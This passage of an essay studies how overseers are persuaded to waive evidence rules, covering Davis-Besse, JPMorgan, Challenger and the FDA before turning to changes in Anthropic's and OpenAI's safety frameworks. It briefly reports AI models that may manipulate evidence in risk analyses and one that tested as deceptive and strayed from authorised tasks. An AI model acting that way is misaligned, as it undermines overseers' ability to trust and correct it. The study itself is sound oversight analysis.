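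That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February instead of 30 March, run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F, limit maintenance on the backup safety systems so that they stayed available, and provide extra training and dedicated staff. A dozen or more NRC staff met to consider the offer. When they voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, three favoured the order. The manager in charge then asked them to vote on whether a nozzle was likely to fly out, or anything else serious was likely to happen, before 16 February. Everybody agreed that neither was likely, and the agency dropped the order.

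The second question was much easier for the company. The agency had asked plants to show that they could run safely without an inspection, but now its staff had to say whether they expected an accident. Someone can think an accident is unlikely without believing that anyone has shown the plant to be safe. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a similar problem. The NRC thought it needed proof of a leak before it could order a plant to shut down for breaking the rule against leaks, but it could get that proof only if the plant shut down.

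The deadline was also hard to defend. The staff had picked 31 December because it gave plants five months to arrange inspections, but nobody had a good answer when the commissioners' advisers asked why 5 January would be any more dangerous. Almost any deadline can be attacked this way, since a single extra day never adds much risk. On day eighty of its trial, the vaccine board could expect someone to argue that ten more days wouldn't make any difference.

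GAO found that the safeguards were worth little. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because running the reactor seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff did value the company's promise to dedicate an operator to switching on emergency cooling, but after agreeing to the delay they learned that this operator would have other duties. The agency had calculated that cracked nozzles raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by about 1 in 18,500. That was more than five times the largest increase its own guidelines would normally allow, and GAO's consultants thought the figure was too low. Officials replied that the delay was short and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. They didn't give the company a written explanation of their decision until a year later.

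In the inspection that began in February, workers found cracks in five nozzles. During the repairs, they discovered that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the lid's six-inch steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. The plant stayed closed for two years.

According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), FirstEnergy conceded that the government could prove the company's employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay. Prosecutors accused two employees and a contractor of claiming that past inspections had covered parts of the lid that nobody could inspect. Juries later convicted the two employees and acquitted the contractor.

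In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected most of the inspector general's criticism on behalf of the whole commission. He argued that the agency hadn't broken its own rule, because the original request had allowed plants to justify a later date. He also said that the cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted and that nobody had known about the hole. He called judging the decision by what workers found afterwards "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

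He had a point. The hole had probably been growing for years, so a December inspection would have found almost the same damage, and the delay added only about seven weeks of danger. But the staff had estimated the danger from cracks because that was the danger they knew about. One NRC engineer said corrosion of the lid "was not on the radar screen". A calculation of known risks can't replace an inspection that might reveal an unknown one, and the vaccine board should remember this if the system offers a forecast of its own reliability in place of the trial.

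### JPMorgan's traders get a new risk model

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. The bank limited the office's value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's bets on corporate debt took it past its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank past a $125 million limit for four days in a row.

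The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a higher limit of $140 million until the end of the month. According to the request, the office had developed an improved model that the bank's reviewers were expected to approve shortly. They approved it, and the office's measured risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This put the office well within its limit again, although its positions were no safer than before.

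The traders argued that the old model overstated their risk. The office had been working on a replacement since 2011, partly to prepare for new rules on bank capital, so they hadn't invented this argument for the occasion. It was also plausible, because a risk model can be too cautious. The bank had a sensible safeguard too, since a separate group of specialists had to approve every new model.

But those specialists were under pressure from the office to work quickly. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets, into which somebody had to copy figures by hand. The reviewers approved it on the understanding that the office would automate this process, which it never did. One formula also mistakenly divided a number by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result. It isn't clear how much of the drop in measured risk came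 from this error. There is no sign that the traders knew about it, though they did know that a lower figure would give them more room to trade.

They used the room to expand the portfolio, which by the end of March had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the face value of its contracts. It eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank returned to the old model, which nearly doubled its figure for the office's average first-quarter risk, from $67 million to $129 million.

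The bank had another warning in late February, when a different measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year, reached $6.3 billion. The office's chief risk officer thought the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate was close to the final loss partly by luck, but he had dismissed it and accepted a new measure that showed less risk.

Keeping the old model might not have prevented the loss. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly ignored them or raised the limits. The government's bank examiners also received notice of the January breach and the new model, and asked few questions. The new model did the most damage by making the breach disappear, so nobody had to decide whether to allow it.

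### Challenger and the booster seals

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. NASA originally counted on the second ring as a backup. By late 1982, tests had shown that it might not seal if the first one failed, so NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983 officials waived the requirement for a reliable backup, and the flights continued.

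Hot gas damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Damage became common in 1984 and 1985, and after a flight in April 1985, engineers found a joint in which the first ring had never sealed and the second had begun to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then imposed a launch constraint, which meant the shuttle shouldn't fly until somebody had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He waived his own constraint for the next six flights and then for Challenger's last flight. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the disaster, reported in 1986 that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

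Each waiver had a reason. Damaged rings had come back from earlier flights, and tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than any had lost so far and still seal. Engineers still expected the backup ring to help in most circumstances, and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, was working on a better joint. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized this reasoning in an appendix to its report. Some officials were reassured that gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers hadn't meant the rings to burn at all, so any burning meant that something was wrong.

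On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest previous launch. They feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. Mulloy objected that they were inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, conferred privately and overruled their engineers. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the commission that NASA had expected them to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and its crew of seven died.

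The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called what she found the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would notice damage that their design didn't allow for and formally report that the risk had gone up. They would then analyse the damage, find a reason to consider it acceptable, and launch. Once the shuttle returned, that amount of damage counted as normal. The next review compared new damage with it instead of with the original design, so the standard fell a little each time without anyone proposing to lower it.

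Vaughan thought that the booster team had largely followed NASA's rules, and the waivers were a formal procedure with paperwork and meetings. On her account, an honest and careful group can talk itself into a disaster without an outside persuader. This is more troubling than the habitual rule-breaking that many people now use her phrase to describe.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, argued that Vaughan blamed culture for what was better explained by power. On the night before the launch, he argued, managers with a schedule to keep overruled engineers who could see the danger. Boisjoly had also warned his superiors in writing in July 1985 that a failed joint could cost lives, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan could reply that Boisjoly and his colleagues had themselves accepted the joint as flyable in earlier reviews. Her account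 probably explains the years of waivers better than the decision that night. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators drew heavily on her work and found that NASA had slowly come to accept foam striking the shuttle during launch.

### The drug regulator keeps its two months

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medicine in an emergency on less evidence than it normally requires. In the autumn of 2020 it told companies testing Covid-19 vaccines that it wanted a median of at least two months' safety data after the last dose, meaning at least half the volunteers had to be followed for that long. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, reasoned that serious side effects usually appear within about six weeks. Two months of follow-up would also show whether protection outlasted the initial immune response.

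President Trump wanted a vaccine authorised before the election on 3 November, and the requirement made that almost impossible. The FDA sent its written guidance to the White House for clearance in September, and officials there held it up for about two weeks. They saw no clinical or medical reason for the two months, and they could point out that hundreds of Americans were dying every day. They don't seem to have offered any safeguard in exchange.

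On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the formal guidance later that day, and Trump called it a "political hit job" on Twitter. In 2022 a Democratic-controlled subcommittee of the House of Representatives examined the dispute in a report critical of the White House. The main events were already public when they happened.

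Several things helped the agency hold out. It had already told the companies what it wanted, so blocking the document couldn't keep the standard secret. The companies had little reason to fight the standard, because they needed people to trust their vaccines. Nine of them had publicly pledged in September not to seek approval before large trials had shown that their products were safe and effective. Marks had said he would resign rather than let through a vaccine that wasn't ready. The agency had also recently learned the risk of giving way. In March, while the president was promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, it had authorised the drug for Covid-19 on weak evidence, and in June it had to withdraw the authorisation.

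On 9 November Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. They applied for authorisation on 20 November, once they had the two months of safety data, and the FDA granted it on 11 December.

People may have died because of the wait. If Pfizer could otherwise have applied on the day it announced its results, the rule delayed the vaccine by eleven days. In January 2021, when the first doses were starting to protect people, about 3,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day, or 33,000 over eleven days. There were few doses at first, but they went largely to health workers and nursing homes, where many of the deaths were. If having them eleven days sooner would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay led to about 3,300 deaths. The tenth is a guess, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Pfizer had also dropped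 an earlier analysis of its trial data after talking to the FDA, so the agency's caution may have delayed the vaccine by more than eleven days.

The benefits of waiting are harder to judge. The extra data revealed no serious problem with the vaccine. Two months of follow-up also wasn't enough to reveal a rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men, that doctors noticed in 2021 after millions of people had been vaccinated. The main benefit may have been public trust. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, then rose to 60 percent in November. But the good trial results also came out in November, so nobody can tell how much the FDA's firmness contributed to the rise.

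### Comparing the five

| Request | Main argument | What the asker knew and the overseer didn't | Safeguard offered | Decision and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron: exempt the finance chief from the conflict-of-interest code | Quick, cheap deals and protection before the quarter ended | How much he and his investors were making | Approval by executives and short yearly reviews | Granted three times; large losses, then bankruptcy |
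| Davis-Besse: inspect later | An early shutdown would be costly, and past inspections were good | Past inspections had missed parts of the lid | Earlier refuelling, a slightly cooler reactor, a dedicated operator | Granted for about seven weeks; a deep hole, but no accident |
| JPMorgan: measure risk with a new model | The old model overstated the risk | How the traders meant to use the extra room | Review by the bank's own specialists, later automation | Granted; at least $6.2 billion lost |
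| Challenger: fly with damaged seals | Earlier flights had come back safely | Senior officials didn't know of the constraint or the waivers | A backup ring and a future redesign | Granted flight after flight; seven deaths |
| Covid-19 vaccine: drop the two months | No medical reason to wait while people were dying | Probably nothing important | None | Refused; a good vaccine, perhaps thousands of deaths from the delay |

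In the four cases where the overseer gave way, the safeguards depended heavily on the people who wanted the exception. Enron's managers compiled the list of deals that the directors reviewed, and FirstEnergy would have supplied the dedicated operator. JPMorgan's reviewers belonged to a separate group, but the office that wanted the new model had built it and was rushing their review. Such safeguards can make an overseer more willing to approve an exception without making it safer.

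The FDA's refusal is encouraging, but it didn't test how an overseer copes with a better-informed persuader. The agency knew far more about vaccines than the White House did, and the companies that stood to gain from a lower standard weren't asking for one. If Pfizer's scientists had spent October arguing that one month was enough, Marks and his colleagues would have found it much harder to refuse. The vaccine board's position is closer to that of Enron's directors, who faced a confident expert with a deadline and a complicated proposal.

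### The waivers nobody investigates

These cases give a distorted picture of waivers, because four of the five became famous by going wrong. Governments appoint commissions after disasters and near-disasters, but not after an agency extends a deadline without incident.

Davis-Besse was one of two high-risk reactors that missed the December deadline. The other, Unit 2 of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, is little known, and its extension worked out. According to a letter from the NRC, a forced shutdown in September 2001 had led the owner, American Electric Power (AEP), to move a planned refuelling from November to 19 January 2002. The NRC granted a 19-day extension, partly because the reactor had been idle for some of the year. It granted Davis-Besse's extension in the same month, on the same issue. AEP examined the lid during the refuelling shutdown and found five small, shallow signs of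 possible flaws. The following year, it reported that they hadn't grown.

NRC officials defended the process they had used for Davis-Besse by telling GAO that they make about 1,500 licensing decisions a year the same way. The number alone doesn't show that the process is sound, but it does mean that one terrible case is weak evidence of how often the process fails.

Selection also makes it hard to learn which warning signs matter. Suppose an agency grants 1,000 extensions and ten end badly. Applicants had complained about costs in nine of those ten cases, and in 800 of the 990 that ended well. A complaint about costs then raises the chance of a bad outcome only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, the same as for the superior persuader's success. An inquiry that examined only the ten bad cases could mistake the complaints for a clear warning. Time pressure, outside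 experts who stayed silent and long lists of safeguards appear repeatedly in the four failures, but nobody has counted how often they appear in waivers that caused no trouble.

Refusals have the opposite bias. Americans remember Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s, because the drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. A reviewer who delays a good drug for a year may cause more deaths than a bad drug would have, but the patients who die waiting usually don't know they could have had it. The FDA's two months are unusual because the disease was killing so many people that outsiders could at least try to estimate the deaths from waiting.

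Leaving out cases can hide a pattern, as it did the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers looking for a link between temperature and ring damage concentrated on flights that had come back with damaged rings. Those flights had launched in both warm and cool weather, so they showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, whose records NASA already had. Rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, but on all four flights at 63°F or colder. For most waivers that ended well, no comparable records exist, so an overseer who wants to know which requests should be granted has to start keeping them.

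## How AI companies have changed their own evidence requirements

Changes to evidence rules are easier to trace at AI companies than at most overseers, because several companies publish their rules, called frontier safety frameworks, along with the revisions. A framework sets out how a company will handle catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It usually names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and the safeguards or evidence the company needs once a model reaches it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI.

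An AI company writes its own rule, applies for approval under it and decides whether to grant the approval, whereas the vaccine board and its applicant are separate parties. Anthropic, for example, can lower a standard without any outsider's consent. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, usually makes the final decision on whether the company has assessed its risks well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

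### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the matching safeguards weren't ready. The one narrow exception was for an "extreme emergency". The policy's example, as Williams and Freund quote it, was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help defend against it.

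Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, considerably widened the exception, which had covered a disaster that might never happen. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. That could easily happen in an ordinary year of competition. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act.

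| Version | Date | Main changes to the evidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders |
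| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; the "affirmative case" becomes a recommendation; regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Narrower definition of the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated-research threshold revised again; fewer staff see the full risk reports |

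Some of the smaller changes followed breaches. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in the log on its policy page that it had fallen short of the policy's letter in four ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it hadn't designed tests to show the safety margin the policy called for. In three of the four cases, it responded by changing or clarifying the rule. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had created more than minimal risk, and it argued that a three-month deadline produced rushed, worse tests. That may well be true, and the company deserves credit for disclosing breaches that nobody else had reported. But doubling the time allowed also made another breach less likely without requiring better tests.

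Anthropic made the change in version 2.2 just before it had to meet the standard in question. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its next security level had to stop. Earlier versions had excluded only those working for a state. Eight days later, it put that security level into effect for a new model. Anthropic explained that the level mainly guarded against biological weapons made by people with modest resources, who would be more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it. An outsider could accept this reasoning and still wonder whether anyone would have proposed the change if no launch had been approaching.

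### Version 3.0

By early 2026, the rule under the most strain concerned automated research. If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals their makers didn't intend and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed this threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

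Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, the duty to write an affirmative case, and the commitment to pause. A new list of recommendations for the whole industry includes a "strong argument" that the risks are under control, but Anthropic doesn't commit to providing one unilaterally.

Anthropic probably didn't invent the change to get Opus 4.6 past the rule, although the timing looks suspicious. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, dates the effort to February 2025 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The company's leaders changed the rule because they expected it to constrain them soon. Karnofsky says they saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years.

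Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It must now also publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade itself on but isn't bound to meet. Williams and Freund describe the main change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The same facts about rivals can therefore lead to different decisions, because when those facts are uncertain, the old policy leaned towards the stricter safeguards and the new one leans towards the weaker ones.

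In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) considers an easily satisfied definition of the higher safeguards, which the policy had left undefined, but rejects this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Such a definition would have made the change less visible, since the pause commitment would have stayed in the text with no effect. Anthropic instead amended the policy openly, which let critics see what it had given up.

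### The argument about rivals

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was that its competitors wouldn't pause. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, and that if only the careful ones paused, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast development moves. The careful ones would also fall behind and lose the ability to do useful safety research.

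The company had hoped in 2023 that reaching a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act. Instead, it entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But a large laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high, and by the time such a trial ended, newer models had come out. American politics had also turned away from regulation. The highest safeguards might also be beyond any single company, since the research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

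Karnofsky, who stresses that he speaks for himself, doesn't think the race is a coordination problem among companies that would all rather slow down. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would welcome another company's pause as an opportunity. He expects that a pause without convincing evidence of danger would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He also suggests that a company may do more for regulation by staying in front, just as the player who is ahead in a game can most credibly offer a draw. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but he has little confidence that he could describe them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

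A sceptic can check parts of this argument without trusting Anthropic, because RAND has no stake in the company's policy and anyone can watch whether rivals slow down. The most important claim, that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than with Anthropic paused, is harder to check. A reckless developer would make the same claim about itself as readily as a careful one, so an overseer learns very little from hearing it.

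The argument also tends to be self-fulfilling. If each company carries on because it expects the others to, each will be right. Anthropic may still be correct that it can't change the pattern alone, but rivals will be close behind at later thresholds too. Because the argument would apply each time, it is a reason to replace the rule, as Anthropic did, rather than to make an exception.

### Thresholds that nobody wants to reach

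Karnofsky's other main argument is that the strict rule was making the company's risk assessments less honest. Under the old policy, if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow or pause, potentially for years, because he saw no plausible way to have security that could withstand state attackers ready in time. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. His admission of that pressure is more believable than most of what a company says about itself because it is unflattering.

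A hypothetical example shows the damage such pressure can do. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Assessors under no pressure would miss a real crossing 20 percent of the time, and assessors who know that a crossing would halt the company would miss it 70 percent of the time. Neither group raises false alarms. If assessors report that the model is below the threshold, the chance that it has actually crossed is 17 percent if they were under no pressure and 41 percent if they were.

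Removing the pause as a penalty would make the assessors' reports more accurate. The pressure arises because the people a pause would hurt also decide whether a threshold has been crossed, so Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let an outsider decide. Karnofsky says version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only at a very high threshold because an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage, and the company couldn't answer in public without revealing secrets. He adds that many potential reviewers have friends at Anthropic or might receive donations from its employees. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower, and that part of the reason it isn't is that the team ran short of time.

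These difficulties are real, but his argument is incomplete. He shows that a company shouldn't judge whether it has triggered its own pause, which is also a reason to have someone else decide. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could do more to help create suitable reviewers, for example by committing to work with them.

Anthropic could also have invoked an escape clause. In 2023 the evaluation group METR, with which Karnofsky developed the idea, had suggested that a company invoking such a clause should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would alarm anybody. He thinks other companies would only learn that they could scrap commitments that became inconvenient. He also thought it would confuse staff to work towards achievable goals while unachievable ones officially remained in force.

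Version 3 does make it harder to use the argument about rivals in one case. Anthropic may judge that AI is creating a high risk across the industry but want to go ahead because its own models add little to that risk. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, which must also explain what Anthropic knows about its rivals' safeguards and what it has done to seek regulation. The trust can block a decision to proceed only in this case, which is where the company would be most tempted to excuse itself.

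According to the public record, people rather than an AI made these arguments, but they show how a case for an exception succeeds. AI is already taking part in this kind of assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind such reports and may be good at manipulating evidence, so the analysis should meet very high standards. This warning is among the policy's recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

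### People who thought the policy was binding

One commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the company's scaling policy bound it. The commenter had been asking about another supposed promise, not to push AI capabilities forward. Employees answered that this promise had been vague at best, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and people should hold the company to it. The commenter also recalled warning them that no company could achieve security that would withstand state attackers in time, and that Anthropic would have to change the standard. By this account, employees dismissed the warning and told the commenter to defer to the company's security chief.

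The commenter concluded that Anthropic had broken a promise, but did not criticize Karnofsky, who had been clear and consistent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. An engineer who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause could not recover the years she spent there, even if a 2026 blog post argued well for the change.

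Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism. He points out that the policy always let the company revise it, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He wishes people would judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but he doesn't want every policy change to be hard.

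This is an appealing standard, but somebody has to tell good reasons from bad ones when a change is proposed. Anthropic wrote its commitment in 2023 partly because outsiders doubted that a company under commercial pressure could do that. If everyone judges each change only on its merits, having made the promise gives no additional reason to keep it, and Schauer would hardly call it a rule. Karnofsky's best reply is that the rewrite took a year of effort, so the policy was hard to change. But it was hard because colleagues resisted, and another company's staff might have resisted less.

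Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, because they think this makes it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and skip the new reporting. They became more positive after studying the details. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its extra contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, and they think it could have promised more without giving up much, such as requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

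They were also less troubled than others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their calm and the commenter's anger may both be reasonable, since a promise that experts doubt can still mislead people who believe it.

### What happened at the next threshold

The automated-research threshold provides an early test of Karnofsky's claim that declarations are more honest when the consequences are weaker. Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of earlier progress into one. Anthropic then revised the definition twice within five months. In April it specified that the overall rate of progress must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. If AI systems would normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve about 81-fold that year to meet the threshold. In July it decided that steady progress wouldn't meet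 the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. It says the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that this has been hard to define. But both revisions ruled out an easier way of reaching the threshold. The text alone doesn't show whether the company was correcting a poor definition or moving the threshold as it got close to reaching it.

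Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In a partly independent check, METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

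The public can't repeat METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the group had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is much better than relying on the company's word.

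On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model didn't meet the threshold by itself.

The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction, since Anthropic made it early, based on a forecast, when the old policy might have required a pause. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. METR had also published its doubts five days earlier. The legal risk or METR's publication could have encouraged Anthropic to be candid even without any change to the policy.

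Reaching the threshold now has milder consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all its important AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and better searches for ways around its safeguards. It must delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it both lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Few companies in a close race will have such evidence. Version 3.4 was still the newest policy listed on Anthropic's policy page, which was last updated on 2 December 2026.

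### OpenAI's clause and the outside checks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

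These conditions require more than pointing to competition, and the public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and the last one permits weak safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 9, 8 and 3 on some scale, and the third releases a dangerous model. If the other two had the same clause, both could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. The test of overall risk should prevent this, but the more harm the third company is already doing, the easier it is to argue that a little more makes no difference.

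California has made such changes harder to hide. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't let anybody refuse a change or test the justification, so a persuasive explanation satisfies it even if the reasoning is unsound. The law may also give companies a reason to promise less, because they can now face penalties for breaking their written commitments. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for these legal duties, so its best-known promises can differ from its legally required ones.

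Outside graders can put some pressure on companies that the law doesn't, although a poor grade doesn't stop a release. For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, seven reviewers assessed companies on 37 indicators. Karnofsky similarly hopes that observers will compare what companies publish about their risks and embarrass the ones that do it badly. The Future of Life Institute organised a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, so it may choose indicators that favour firm promises over flexible plans. Readers can allow for this by giving more weight to the individual indicators, some of which are matters of fact, than to the overall grades.

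### Two delays in the autumn of 2026

Both companies held back in the autumn of 2026, despite strong pressure from competitors to move quickly. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

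Jain's explanation sounds as if OpenAI applied a rule, since it describes a test, a standard and a model that failed. If OpenAI fixed the pass mark before it saw the results, this would be a good example of a company keeping to its evidence rule under commercial pressure. If its managers set no pass mark and judged the results unacceptable when they saw them, they made a sensible fresh judgement. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened unless a company publishes the pass mark beforehand. The difference matters for the next model, because managers without a fixed pass mark could accept a similar result when a rival has just launched.

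Anthropic's delay looks more clearly like judgement. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work that advances the frontier to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. He wanted to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety".

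The delay came three weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold, but the policy's plan for that threshold doesn't include a pause. The company may also have decided earlier, since its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*|

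, the company's recent steps appear as voluntary and unilateral ones that he hopes to formalise over time.

Anthropic gave up some time without being forced to, which counts against the view that a company without a binding rule will never hold back. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly by itself. In October Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone. Neither was badly wrong, because six weeks is short compared with the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old commitment might have caused.

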